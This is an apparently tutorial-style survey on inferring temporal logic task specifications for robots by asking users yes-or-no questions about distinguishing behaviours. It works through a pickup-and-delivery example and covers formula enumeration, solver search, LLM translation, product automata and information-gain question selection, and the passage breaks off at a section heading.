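# Asking People Questions to Decide Between Candidate Temporal Logic Specifications

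## Temporal rules, candidate formulas and the questions a person can answer

A temporal logic specification is a rule about the order in which events may happen, written in a formal language so that a computer can check any record of behaviour against it. Engineers use such rules to verify software, monitor running systems and set tasks for robots. The people who know best what a robot should do often cannot write these rules, so researchers have built programs that infer them from a few demonstrations or a sentence of instruction. Many rules usually fit the same input. One way to choose between them is to find a behaviour that some of these rules allow and others forbid, show it to the person and ask whether it is acceptable, which the person can judge without knowing logic.

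### Tasks that depend on history

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually assumes that the reward at each moment depends only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov assumption, and many ordinary tasks violate it. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to pick up a box in one place and then deliver it to another. If the state records only where the robot is and what it carries, a robot standing empty-handed at the delivery point may have just put the box down, or it may never have fetched one. Telling these cases apart requires the history. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) lists other examples, which include bringing coffee only after someone has asked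 for it, closing doors after opening them, and getting permission before entering a restricted area. Setting a dinner table is another, if the plate has to go down before the bowl.

Standard learning algorithms cannot work with such rewards directly, so the usual remedy is to add memory to the state. Brafman and colleagues explain that in the coffee case, adding one fact, whether a request came earlier, makes the reward Markovian again. With a temporal logic formula, a program can do this step automatically. It translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a state machine that reads a record of behaviour step by step and accepts or rejects it at the end. The automaton's state holds what matters about the past, and pairing it with the state of the environment gives a problem that ordinary algorithms can solve. This process cannot detect a wrong formula, so a robot trained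 on a slightly wrong rule will learn the slightly wrong task as well as it would have learned the right one.

### Propositions, traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step. Most of what follows uses only p, "the robot picks up an object", and d, "the robot delivers an object". A trace records one behaviour as a sequence of steps, each listing the propositions true at that step. The trace {p};{d} has two steps, a pickup and then a delivery. In the step {p,d} both happen, and in the step {} neither does.

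Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for rules about such sequences. It began as a way to specify computer programs that run indefinitely, so its traces are infinite. Robots finish their tasks, and for them researchers mostly use LTLf, the version for finite traces. The two share a syntax. Formulas start from atomic propositions and combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), where p → q is true whenever p is false. To these LTLf adds four temporal operators:

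- X φ, "next": there is a next step, and φ holds at it.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step of the trace.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step of the trace.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

"Until" needs a formal clause, since English leaves its edges vague. Number the steps of a trace σ from 0 to n, and write σ, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step i of σ". Then, following De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*:

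σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a j with i ≤ j ≤ n such that σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some step. If ψ holds immediately, φ never needs to hold, and φ may be false at the step where ψ becomes true. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ is shorthand for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula, or the formula accepts the trace, when the formula holds at step 0.

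A formula can change meaning when traces are finite. At the last step, X φ is false whatever φ is, because no next step exists. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, give a formula that requires p to hold now and, whenever it holds, to fail at the next step and hold again at the one after. Over infinite traces this describes strict alternation, but no finite trace satisfies it, because the last p always requires two more steps. Formulas that differ over infinite traces can also become equivalent over finite ones. Over infinite traces, G F d requires deliveries to keep recurring forever, while F G d requires every step from some point on to be a delivery. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both mean that d holds at the last step.

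### One demonstration, four rules

Consider a service robot that picks up objects and delivers them, an example adapted from Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. The user demonstrates the task once, by steering the robot through {p};{d}. Here are four formulas the user might have had in mind:

- A = F d. At some point the robot delivers.
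- B = G(p → F d). Whenever the robot picks something up, it delivers at that same step or later.
- C = G(p → X F d). Whenever the robot picks something up, it delivers at a strictly later step.
- D = G(p → X(¬p U d)). Whenever the robot picks something up, it delivers at a later step and picks up nothing else in between.

All four formulas accept the demonstration. A accepts it because step 1 contains a delivery. The other three impose a condition only where there is a pickup. The only pickup is at step 0, and the delivery at step 1 satisfies the condition in all three. In D, the clause ¬p U d applies from step 1 and holds immediately because d is already true there.

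They are still four different rules. If the robot delivers something and then picks up an object that it never delivers, {d};{p}, it satisfies A and breaks the rest. If it picks up and delivers within one step, {p,d}, it satisfies A and B but not C or D. If it picks up two objects and makes a single delivery, {p};{p};{d}, it breaks only D. The target formula is the one that captures what the person wants, and the learner is the program that has to infer it. In Roy and Huang's example, the target is D.

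A sentence of instruction can still leave several formulas possible. "Every pickup must be followed by a delivery" rules out A, but leaves open whether a delivery in the same step counts as following and whether one delivery can count for two pickups. Saha and colleagues found this problem when they audited datasets used to test translation from English into temporal logic. One item reads "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. A strict reading forbids the robot to visit AP2 before it reaches AP1. A looser reading allows an earlier visit to AP2 as long as the robot later goes to AP1 and then stays at AP2. Each reading gives a different formula. In two of the datasets, such ambiguities were common enough that the auditors removed 60 pairs of sentence and formula, 31% of the total.

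Those were short sentences. When Saha and colleagues had four language-model generators each translate sections of the Virginia driving code, which average 273 words, the four agreed in meaning on only 25% of the sections. On a benchmark of sentences averaging nine words, they agreed on about 87%. Disagreement on this scale shows that the text alone leaves a great deal to interpretation, though agreement wouldn't prove a translation correct, since four models can make the same mistake.

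### Why more demonstrations do not settle it

Asking the user for more demonstrations fails because demonstrations are positive examples, traces the target accepts, and positive examples never count against a rule for being too permissive. As Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) observe in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, the formula "true", which accepts everything, fits any set of positive examples. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone cannot exactly identify every target in certain classes of formal languages, even with endless data, and the languages that LTLf formulas define form one such class. Among the four candidates, C accepts every trace that D accepts, and B accepts every trace that C accepts. If the user wants D, no number of correct demonstrations will rule out B or C. Only a demonstration in which the robot does nothing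 would rule out A, since {} satisfies B, C and D but contains no delivery, and a user is unlikely to demonstrate a delivery task that way.

Negative examples, traces that the target formula rejects, would identify the formula, but people find them hard to supply. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, note that positive examples cannot identify the formula, and that users who can easily show how to do a task are confused when asked to show how not to do it. There are endless ways to get a task wrong, and most are uninformative because every candidate already rejects them. With self-driving cars or medical devices, a real negative example may also involve an injury.

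Gavran and colleagues generate some negative examples automatically. They assume that a user who demonstrates a task stops once it is done, so every shorter beginning of the demonstration must be a failure. For {p};{d} this yields the negative example {p}, a pickup with no delivery. The assumption is reasonable, but the example does not help the learner choose among A, B, C and D, because all four reject it. The learner needs a judgement on a behaviour that some candidates accept and others reject. Unlike the user, it can work out which behaviours those are.

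### Membership queries and equivalence queries

The terms for such questions come from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which studies how a learner can identify an unknown set by questioning a teacher who knows it. The teacher can be a person or, in many experiments, a program with access to the target set.

A membership query is a question about whether an item belongs to a set. For temporal rules, the item is a trace, and the question is whether that trace is acceptable. The answer is a single bit, yes or no.

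In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole hypothesis, such as a formula or an automaton, and asks whether it is exactly right. If it is not, the teacher must return a counterexample, an item on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. Angluin illustrates the difference from a membership query with poker, where the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner shows two hands and asks whether the first wins. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose "all pairs in which the first hand has two or three cards of equal value", and the teacher could answer with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which fits the description even though the first hand loses.

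Equivalence queries are much harder for a person to answer than membership queries. Suppose the user wants D and the learner proposes C, which is G(p → X F d). To answer correctly, the user must notice that C allows two pickups for one delivery and construct a trace that shows this, such as {p};{p};{d}. A membership query supplies the trace, so the user only has to classify it. Angluin doubted that a human expert would answer equivalence queries correctly, but thought it reasonable to ask one to classify cases. Roy and Huang drop equivalence queries because, they argue, non-experts cannot judge whether a formula captures precisely what they intend. Experts may not do much better. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how researchers and learners understand LTL, using three written surveys and a round of talk-aloud sessions over two years, and found several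 misconceptions about what formulas mean. Someone who approves a formula may therefore have in mind a rule that the formula does not express.

Angluin also saw a weakness in membership queries. The learner has to produce a complete, realistic case, which may be very hard when the cases are X-rays of possible tumours. A trace is easier to show realistically, since a simulator can animate it or a robot can perform it.

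The learner maintains a candidate set, also called the version space in the literature, which contains the formulas compatible with all the answers so far. Formally, let S be the set of traces labelled so far, each with label 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable. A formula ψ belongs to the candidate set if, for every trace w in S, ψ accepts w exactly when the label of w is 1. In the delivery example, the set starts as A, B, C and D, and shrinks to C and D once the user rejects {p,d}. In practice, the learner searches a bounded class of formulas, often a very large one, and if the target is outside that class, the learner cannot find it however many questions it asks.

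No membership query can distinguish between equivalent formulas, because they accept exactly the same traces, however different they look. C, for instance, is equivalent to G(p → F X d), since both require a delivery at some step after each one where p holds. A learner that tried to separate the two by asking questions would never finish, but it doesn't need to, because both formulas give the robot the same task.

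### From demonstration to formula

In a simple case, two yes-or-no questions can be enough to choose among four candidate rules, as an example from Gavran and colleagues' system LtlTalk shows. A user tells a simulated robot to take one red item from a certain tile and demonstrates this once. The system proposes four readings: pick one red item there, pick one item of any colour, pick every red item, or pick every red item after crossing a wet tile. It then shows the robot picking up a green triangle from that tile. The user rejects this, which eliminates the "any colour" reading. Next, the system shows the robot keeping to dry tiles and taking one of two red items. The user accepts this, which eliminates the two "every red item" readings and leaves the intended rule.

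Other systems differ in the details, and some need no list of candidates at all, among them Angluin's own algorithm for learning automata. Where there is a list, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Build the candidates.** The learner collects formulas that fit the demonstration and any instruction that came with it.
2. **Find a distinguishing trace.** This is a trace that one candidate accepts and another rejects. It should also be a feasible trace, one that can occur in the environment at hand. If no trace whatever separates two candidates, they are equivalent, and the learner can drop one of them without asking anything.
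3. **Choose the best one.** Many traces may qualify, and some promise more than others: {p,d} splits the four delivery candidates two against two, so either answer halves the set.
4. **Ask.** The person watches the behaviour, or reads a description of it, and judges whether it is acceptable.
5. **Update.** The learner deletes every candidate that disagrees with the answer. Some learners adjust probabilities instead: Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, maintain a belief over candidate formulas and revise it after each judgement.
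6. **Stop, or return to step 2.** The learner can stop once all remaining candidates are equivalent. It may also stop earlier, at the price of some remaining doubt, when the person's time runs out or the leading candidate looks likely enough.

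## Building the list of candidates and finding behaviours on which they differ

The way a learner builds its list of candidates limits which formulas it can choose. Researchers have built these lists by enumerating all small formulas, using a solver to search for formulas that fit, drawing formulas from a probability distribution, or having a language model translate the instruction several times.

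### Enumerating formulas by size

The most direct method is to write down every formula up to some size and keep those that fit. Roy and Huang measure size by counting the nodes of a formula's syntax tree, with a proposition or its negation counting as one node. In the delivery example, A (F d) has size 2, B (G(p → F d)) 5, C (G(p → X F d)) 6 and D (G(p → X(¬p U d))) 7.

Their learner builds formulas from the bottom up, starting with p, ¬p, d and ¬d at size 1. Putting X, F or G in front of each gives the twelve formulas of size 2, including A. For larger sizes, the learner puts a temporal operator in front of a formula one size smaller, or joins two smaller formulas with ∧, ∨, → or U. It skips some formulas that duplicate smaller ones, such as F F d, which is equivalent to F d. A new formula joins the candidate set only if it agrees with every trace labelled so far, but the learner also has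 to store the formulas that fail, because it can use them to build larger ones. For example, d fails on the demonstration {p};{d} because no delivery happens at step 0, but the learner needs d to build F d.

Enumeration finds every candidate formula within the size limit. The learner also does most of the computation only once, because after each answer it only has to delete formulas. The drawback is that the number of formulas grows quickly with size. In tests with three propositions, where the learner searched one size beyond the target, it generated an average of about 56,000 formulas for targets of size 5, 536,000 for size 6 and 3.9 million for size 7.

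### Letting a solver search

A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The learner describes an unknown formula with variables such as "node 3 carries the operator U", "node 1 is the left child of node 3" and "the part of the formula below node 3 holds at step 1 of this trace". Some constraints make the nodes form a proper syntax tree. Others relate the truth of each node to the truth of its children, following the semantics of LTLf. The rest require the root to be true at step 0 of every acceptable trace and false at step 0 of every unacceptable one. Any solution describes a formula that fits the answers, so the learner doesn't have to list every candidate.

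To get a second formula, the learner adds a constraint that forbids the first solution and runs the solver again. This is slow because one formula has many solutions. The encoding numbers the nodes so that children come before their parents, which still leaves a choice of order. Even p U d has two encodings, one with p as node 1 and one with d as node 1, and D has ten. To discard a rival that is equivalent to its current hypothesis, the learner has to forbid the rival's encodings one at a time, then do the same for every other equivalent formula within the size limit.

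Roy and Huang ran both methods on the same targets. For targets of size 7, with a size limit of 8, a run took 8.8 seconds on average with enumeration and 22.4 seconds with the solver. With the limit at 9, a single enumeration run took 70 seconds, while only two of eight solver runs finished within ten minutes. With the limit at 10, none of the eight solver runs did. In all sixteen of these solver runs, the learner already had a formula equivalent to the target and spent the remaining time forbidding encodings. The solver used less memory, needing about 0.6 GB at limit 9, compared with about 3.4 GB for the 31 million formulas that enumeration generated. Enumeration is therefore the better choice for small formulas over few propositions, and a solver makes sense when memory runs out or only a few candidates are needed.

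### Drawing formulas from a posterior

Both methods treat all the formulas that fit as equally good. A Bayesian learner gives each formula φ a probability instead, using the rule

P(φ | demonstration) ∝ P(φ) × P(demonstration | φ).

The first factor on the right is the prior, which can give more weight to short or familiar formulas. The second is the probability that a user who wants φ would give this demonstration. A simple assumption is that the user picks at random among the acceptable traces of a given length. With two propositions there are 16 traces of two steps. A accepts 12 of them, B accepts 11, and C and D accept 6 each. The demonstration {p};{d} therefore has probability 1/12 under A, 1/11 under B and 1/6 under C or D. If the four formulas are equally likely before the demonstration, their probabilities after it are about 16% for A, 18% for B and 33% each for C and D.

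Correct demonstrations can never rule out an overly permissive formula, but under this assumption they make it less likely. When there are too many formulas to weigh one by one, a program can draw a sample from the distribution and use the most frequent formulas as candidates. The belief that Shah and colleagues' robot-training system maintains starts from this kind of inference. The assumption about the user is weak because people demonstrate what they consider typical. A user who wants A may well show a pickup followed by a delivery every time, which would wrongly push the learner towards C and D.

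### Translating the instruction several times

If the user has described the task in words, a language model can use their meaning to propose formulas directly, including long ones that enumeration would never reach. However, these formulas are often wrong. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models English sentences with known LTL formulas, taken from textbooks and the *Little Tricky Logic* studies, and used a model checker to test whether each output was equivalent to the reference. On average across all models and prompts, 24% were. When the models had to build the formula as a Python data structure, the two best, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got more than 61% right. A typical mistake was putting a temporal operator at the wrong level of nesting, and sometimes a model wrote F where G belonged.

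Most of those models are old. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested newer ones on 1,475 formulas, each with four English versions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 69% correct when the prompt included a few examples, and GPT-5.5 reached 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. The team generated most of the formulas at random and had language models paraphrase a word-for-word rendering, so the English is odder than anything a user would say. Some of the paraphrases were also wrong. After the team checked them by hand and rewrote 29% of them, average success rose by about ten percentage points. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), found no study reporting that fewer than 10% of outputs had errors in meaning on open-ended tasks.

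A learner that is going to ask questions anyway doesn't need the first translation to be right. It needs the right formula to be somewhere among its candidates. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k translations is correct. If a model has produced n translations, of which c are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c wrong ones) / (ways to choose k from all n).

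If two of a model's five translations are correct, one chosen at random has a 0.4 probability of being correct (pass@1), and three chosen at random have a 0.9 probability of including a correct one (pass@3). Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used pass@k to evaluate six models on 15 software requirements, with five translations of each requirement per model. They judged general-purpose models good enough to assist with translation. They also measured how often a model's five translations of a requirement agree. High agreement can be a drawback when building a candidate list, because a model that returns the same formula five times has supplied only one candidate. If that formula is wrong, asking a sixth time will probably not help.

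One can also ask a language model for all the readings at once. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a small test of this with ChatGPT and five ambiguous sentences. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL with real-valued signals and time bounds. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, of which 11 matched a reading the researchers had identified by hand. It missed a reading for two of the sentences.

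A more reliable method is to have a language model rewrite the requirement in a restricted form of English in which every sentence has exactly one formula. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou et al., 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system that does this. In its restricted English, "upon limit" refers to the first time a sensor exceeds its limit, and "whenever limit" to every time. When each method could make ten attempts per requirement, ARTEMIS with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced an acceptable formula for 1.57 times as many requirements as the best competing method, probably because models handle English better than logic. However, the method works only for requirements that the restricted English can express.

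### Running two automata side by side

Suppose only two candidate formulas, C and D, remain. The learner needs a distinguishing trace, which satisfies exactly one of them and therefore satisfies (C ∧ ¬D) ∨ (¬C ∧ D). The set of all such traces is the symmetric difference of the two formulas.

In the textbook method for finding one, the learner first translates each formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). The DFA for C needs two states. In state 0 the robot has no delivery pending, and in state 1 it does. The DFA for D needs the same two states and a dead state, ×, which it can never leave. The table lists each automaton's next state, given its current state and what happens at the next step.

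| Formula and state | {} | {p} | {d} | {p,d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, state 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, state 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D, state 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D, state 1 | 1 | × | 0 | 1 |
| D, state × | × | × | × | × |

Both automata start in state 0 and accept a trace if they end in state 0. Before D's automaton reaches ×, their transitions differ in only one case. When the robot picks up something else while it still has a delivery to make, C's automaton stays in state 1 and D's goes to ×.

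The learner then runs both automata on the same trace as a single machine, called the product automaton. Each of its states pairs a state of C's automaton with a state of D's, and the pair is accepting when exactly one of the two states is. From (0,0), a pickup leads to (1,1), a second pickup to (1,×), and then a delivery to (0,×). There C accepts and D rejects, so {p};{p};{d} is a distinguishing trace. The product can reach only these four pairs, and reaching (0,×) takes at least three steps, so no trace of one or two steps separates C from D. If the product could not reach any accepting pair, the two formulas would be equivalent.

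### Searching by formula progression

Automata can become very large, and it is wasteful to build two of them completely when a short trace would settle the matter. Roy and Huang's learner builds only the part of the product it visits, with a technique called formula progression. To progress a formula by one step of a trace is to work out what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The main rules are these:

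- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds at the step, and "false" if it does not.
- X φ becomes φ, with the added condition that at least one more step follows.
- F φ becomes "φ progressed, or F φ".
- G φ becomes "φ progressed, and G φ".
- φ U ψ becomes "ψ progressed, or both φ progressed and φ U ψ".

If the trace stops, the remaining formula gets an end value. "True" and G φ get 1, because nothing more has to happen. "False", X φ, F φ and φ U ψ get 0, because they require something that has not happened. A conjunction gets the lower of its parts' values.

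For C and D, with redundant parts left out, the search goes as follows:

1. It starts with the pair (C, D) and an empty trace. Both formulas begin with G, so both end values are 1 and the formulas agree.
2. It tries each possible first step. {} and {d} contain no pickup and lead back to (C, D). {p} and {p,d} both lead to a new pair, (F d ∧ C, (¬p U d) ∧ D), since a pickup now awaits a later delivery. Both end values are 0, so no one-step trace separates the formulas.
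3. It continues from the new pair. {} changes nothing. {d} supplies the delivery and leads back to (C, D). {p,d} supplies it too, but starts a new wait, so the pair stays the same. With {p}, F d ∧ C stays as it was, but ¬p U d becomes false: there is no delivery at this step, and ¬p has failed. The result is the pair (F d ∧ C, false). Both end values are 0, so no two-step trace works either.
4. From there, {d} turns F d into "true" and leaves (C, false). The end values are now 1 and 0. The search stops and returns {p};{p};{d}.

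The search is breadth first, trying all traces of one length before any longer one, so it returns a trace that is as short as possible. It visits each pair once and abandons a pair whose two halves have become identical, since no continuation could separate them. Only finitely many pairs can arise, so the search always ends, although in the worst case their number is doubly exponential in the size of the formulas. Most comparisons end sooner, because Roy and Huang's learner first tries every trace up to a fixed length, at most 5,000 of them, and this is usually enough. Replacing progression with complete automata led to the same questions in all 100 test runs and made the runs at most 13% longer.

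### Keeping the traces possible and simple

A shortest distinguishing trace may be one that could never happen. For example, {p};{p};{d} is impossible for a robot that has a single gripper, performs one action per step, and has to put down one object before it picks up the next. Asking the user about this trace would waste a question, or worse, the user might reject it simply because it is impossible.

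If the learner has a model of the environment's states and the actions that lead from one to another, it can search over triples of an environment state and the two progressed formulas, following only the transitions the environment allows. For the single-gripper robot, no feasible trace distinguishes between B, C and D, so the learner only has to tell A apart from them. The other three rules are interchangeable as long as the robot has only one gripper.

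If a search checks every pair and finds no disagreement, the formulas are equivalent. If it checks every triple and finds none, they agree on all feasible traces. If it stops at a limit, the formulas may still differ beyond that limit. Roy and Huang cap their search at 100,000 product states and, in environments, at 30 actions, and a learner that reaches the action limit leaves the comparison undecided. Finding no disagreement in a random sample of behaviours is even weaker evidence, because the formulas may differ on a rare behaviour that the sample missed.

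A feasible trace can still be hard to read if it involves many propositions. ARTEMIS avoids this by having the user choose a reading for one fragment of a requirement at a time. For example, the system found nine readings of the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup" in an aviation requirement, including that the pullup comes immediately, at the next step, or eventually. To choose between them, the user sees traces that show only whether the pullup is on or off, without sensor values or pilot modes. Working by fragments also reduces computation, because N fragments with K readings each can produce up to K^N complete formulas, but the system compares only K candidates at a time.

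### LtlTalk: one example and one sentence

LtlTalk, the system that inferred "take one red item" from two answers, combines these steps in a complete procedure. Gavran and colleagues get more information from the user's single demonstration by making two assumptions about how people demonstrate.

The first, "no excessive trace", is that the user stops once the task is done. This is why {p} was a negative example in the delivery task. In the red-item case, it makes each part of the walk to the tile a negative example. The second, "no excessive effort", is that the user does nothing more elaborate than the task requires. If the user picks up two items at once, picking up only one of them must not be enough, which gives another negative example. This adds nothing for the red item, since picking up one item is already the simplest kind of pickup.

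To find candidates, LtlTalk uses an encoding much like the SAT encoding above, but with a solver that can also optimise. The hard constraints require a formula to accept the demonstration and reject the negative examples. The soft constraints favour operators and propositions whose names overlap with the words of the command or their synonyms in the dictionary database WordNet. For example, the word "red" in the command raises the score of propositions about red items. A further objective favours small formulas. The solver returns five candidates one at a time. After each one, LtlTalk excludes only that exact formula, so two of the five may be equivalent.

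To create a question, LtlTalk takes the two best-ranked candidates and uses the solver to construct both a trace and a world for it to happen in. The solver minimises the length of the trace and the number of facts true in the starting world, so the first question about the red item shows a tile with a single green triangle, which is enough to separate "one red item" from "one item of any colour". Once a single formula is left, LtlTalk generalises from the command and stores the result as a grammar rule, so that it can later interpret "take every triangle item from (4,0)" without asking more questions.

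Gavran and colleagues tested LtlTalk on ten tasks whose target formulas they had written themselves. They ran each task five times because the solver can return different candidates each time. The overall average was 2.4 questions and 9.6 seconds of waiting, and every task averaged below four questions and 20 seconds. LtlTalk found the target in 38 of the 50 runs. It succeeded in at least four of the five runs on eight tasks and failed every time on the other two.

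The team then removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. Without the questions, the system would have been right in 15 runs by taking the top-ranked candidate as the answer. It was right in 9 runs without the words of the command, and in 16 without the assumption of no excessive trace. The words and the assumption therefore matter at least as much as the questions, because they determine whether the target makes the short list.

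Enumeration did worse here. In 20 seconds, it reached the targets of only four tasks, or five when the team biased it towards the words of the command. This seems to conflict with Roy and Huang's result, but their formulas use only three propositions. In LtlTalk's world, picking up one red circle makes at least six propositions true at once (a red item, a circle, a red circle, every red item, and so on), so there are far more formulas to enumerate.

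### When the target is not on the list

The target formula was among the five initial candidates in 38 of LtlTalk's 50 runs, and the same number of runs succeeded, so the failures evidently arose in building the list, not in narrowing it down. The two tasks that always failed had targets of size 5 by LtlTalk's count, above the limit of 4.

Distinguishing questions cannot reveal that the intended specification is missing from the list. Each one asks about a trace that some candidate accepts and another rejects, so at least one candidate remains whatever the user answers. Suppose the user wants D, but the learner has only A, B and C. It shows {p,d}, the user rejects it, and A and B are eliminated. The learner returns C, which fits every answer but allows the robot to pick up two objects and make only one delivery, which D forbids. To discover the mistake, the learner would have to ask about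 a trace on which its remaining candidates agree, such as {p};{p};{d}. Such questions usually provide no new information, so the learner has to decide how many are worth the user's time.

Raising the size limit helps, but not always. One of LtlTalk's two failed tasks was "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)", where the target allows either order. With the limit at 5 or 6, the system still returned a smaller formula that fits the demonstration but requires the first item before the second. The other candidates on the list were also wrong. A second demonstration solved the problem. Roy and Huang's learner keeps every formula that fits, instead of five, so it cannot lose the target in this way if the size limit is high enough. In their experiments, they ensured this by setting the limit one above the target's size, but a real user could not tell the learner that size.

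Language models have no size limit, but their lists can also omit the intended formula. Mendoza and colleagues took 218 requirements from fields such as aviation, robotics and medical ventilators, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash propose formulas until one matched a reading that experts considered plausible. For 14% of the requirements, none of 1,000 proposals did. The others needed up to 994 proposals. A stronger model would presumably need fewer, but a list of five or ten translations is clearly not guaranteed to include a plausible one.

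Before counting questions, the same team added the experts' formulas to the lists, so their counts apply only when the target formula is on the list. A program that knew an acceptable formula answered the questions in place of a user. LtlTalk's method compares the top two candidates, and an answer may eliminate only one formula, so a list of n formulas can take n − 1 questions. On these longer lists, the method needed 93 questions for one requirement. ARTEMIS, which looks for traces that split the list in half, never needed more than 11.

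## Choosing which behaviour to ask about

When there are many candidates, the choice of question can matter a great deal, as the gap between ARTEMIS and LtlTalk's method shows. Rules for choosing a question range from picking any trace that distinguishes between candidates to calculating how much the learner can expect to learn from each answer.

### Splitting the candidates evenly

A learner's simplest strategy is to ask about any distinguishing trace. Either answer eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner needs at most N − 1 questions to choose among N formulas, no two of which are equivalent.

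The learner can usually do better by asking about the trace that splits the candidates most evenly. For each trace, it counts how many candidates accept and how many reject, then picks the trace whose smaller count is largest. In the delivery example that trace is {p,d}, which A and B accept and C and D reject. One more question then leaves a single candidate. If A and B remain, the learner asks about {}, a single step in which nothing happens, which A rejects and B accepts. If C and D remain, it asks about {p};{p};{d}, which C accepts and D rejects.

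Starting with {} is riskier. If the user rejects it, the target must be A, because only A requires a delivery. If the user accepts it, B, C and D remain. If the learner then asks about {p,d}, it needs two questions in total when the target is B, and three when it is C or D. When all four formulas are equally likely, the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 questions, compared with exactly 2 for a learner that starts with {p,d}.

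Longer or more elaborate traces would not help. C accepts every trace that D accepts, and B accepts every trace that C accepts. A trace without a delivery fails A, and the other three formulas agree about it. Every distinguishing trace therefore splits the four formulas in the same way as {}, {p,d} or {p};{p};{d}.

### Uncertainty sampling and information gain

Counting gives all candidates equal weight, but a Bayesian learner weights them by probability. For any trace, it can add up the probabilities of the candidates that accept it. The sum, a, is the learner's probability that the user will call the trace acceptable. Uncertainty sampling means asking about the trace for which a is nearest 0.5. Shah and colleagues' robot-training system chooses its questions in a similar way.

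Information gain measures the value of a question in bits. It starts from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

H(φ) = −Σ P(φ) log₂ P(φ),

where the sum runs over all candidates. Four equally likely formulas have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain formula has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the expected entropy after it:

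I = H(φ) − expected H(φ given the answer).

Suppose the learner gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.57 bits. If the learner asks about {p,d}, the user accepts it with probability 0.7, which leaves A and B with probabilities 1/7 and 6/7 and an entropy of 0.59 bits. The user rejects it with probability 0.3, which leaves C and D with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is 0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the gain is 0.88 bits.

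There is a shorter way to get the same number. Information gain is symmetric: the answer reduces uncertainty about the formula by exactly as much as knowing the formula would reduce uncertainty about the answer. It can therefore be written as

I = H(answer) − expected H(answer given the formula).

If the user never makes mistakes, anyone who knew the target formula could predict the answer with certainty, so the second term is zero. What remains is the entropy of the predicted answer:

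I = h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

For {p,d}, h(0.7) = 0.88, as before. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to choose questions for a system that writes data-processing programs from examples. The paper sums it up as asking the question whose answer is most uncertain.

The function h peaks at 1 bit when a = 0.5 and falls off equally on both sides, so ranking questions by information gain gives the same order as ranking them by how close a is to 0.5. If all candidates are equally likely, it is also the same as looking for the most even split. The rules for choosing among yes-or-no questions are therefore equivalent as long as the answers are reliable. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) makes the same point for a similar set of definitions.

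The gains for the delivery example, in bits, are:

| Trace | Accepted by | Rejected by | Gain if all are equally likely | Gain with beliefs 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p,d} | A, B | C, D | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| {} | B, C, D | A | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| {p};{p};{d} | A, B, C | D | 0.81 | 0.72 |

{p,d} comes first under both sets of beliefs, but other beliefs can put {} first. If the learner gave A a probability of 0.7 and the other candidates 0.1 each, asking about {} would gain 0.88 bits and asking about {p,d} only 0.72. Starting with {} would then take 1.5 questions on average, because the learner would usually finish after one, while starting with {p,d} would still take 2.

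Another way to calculate the gain is to measure how far each answer would shift the learner's beliefs. Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, do this for a robot that shows a person a movement and asks which parts are good and which are bad. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and weight each answer's shift by the probability of that answer. For error-free answers about a trace, this gives the same formula. An "acceptable" divides the probability of every surviving candidate by a, which is a shift of log₂(1/a) bits. An "unacceptable" is a shift of log₂(1/(1 − a)) bits, and the weighted sum of the two is h(a).

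### Wrong answers and easy questions

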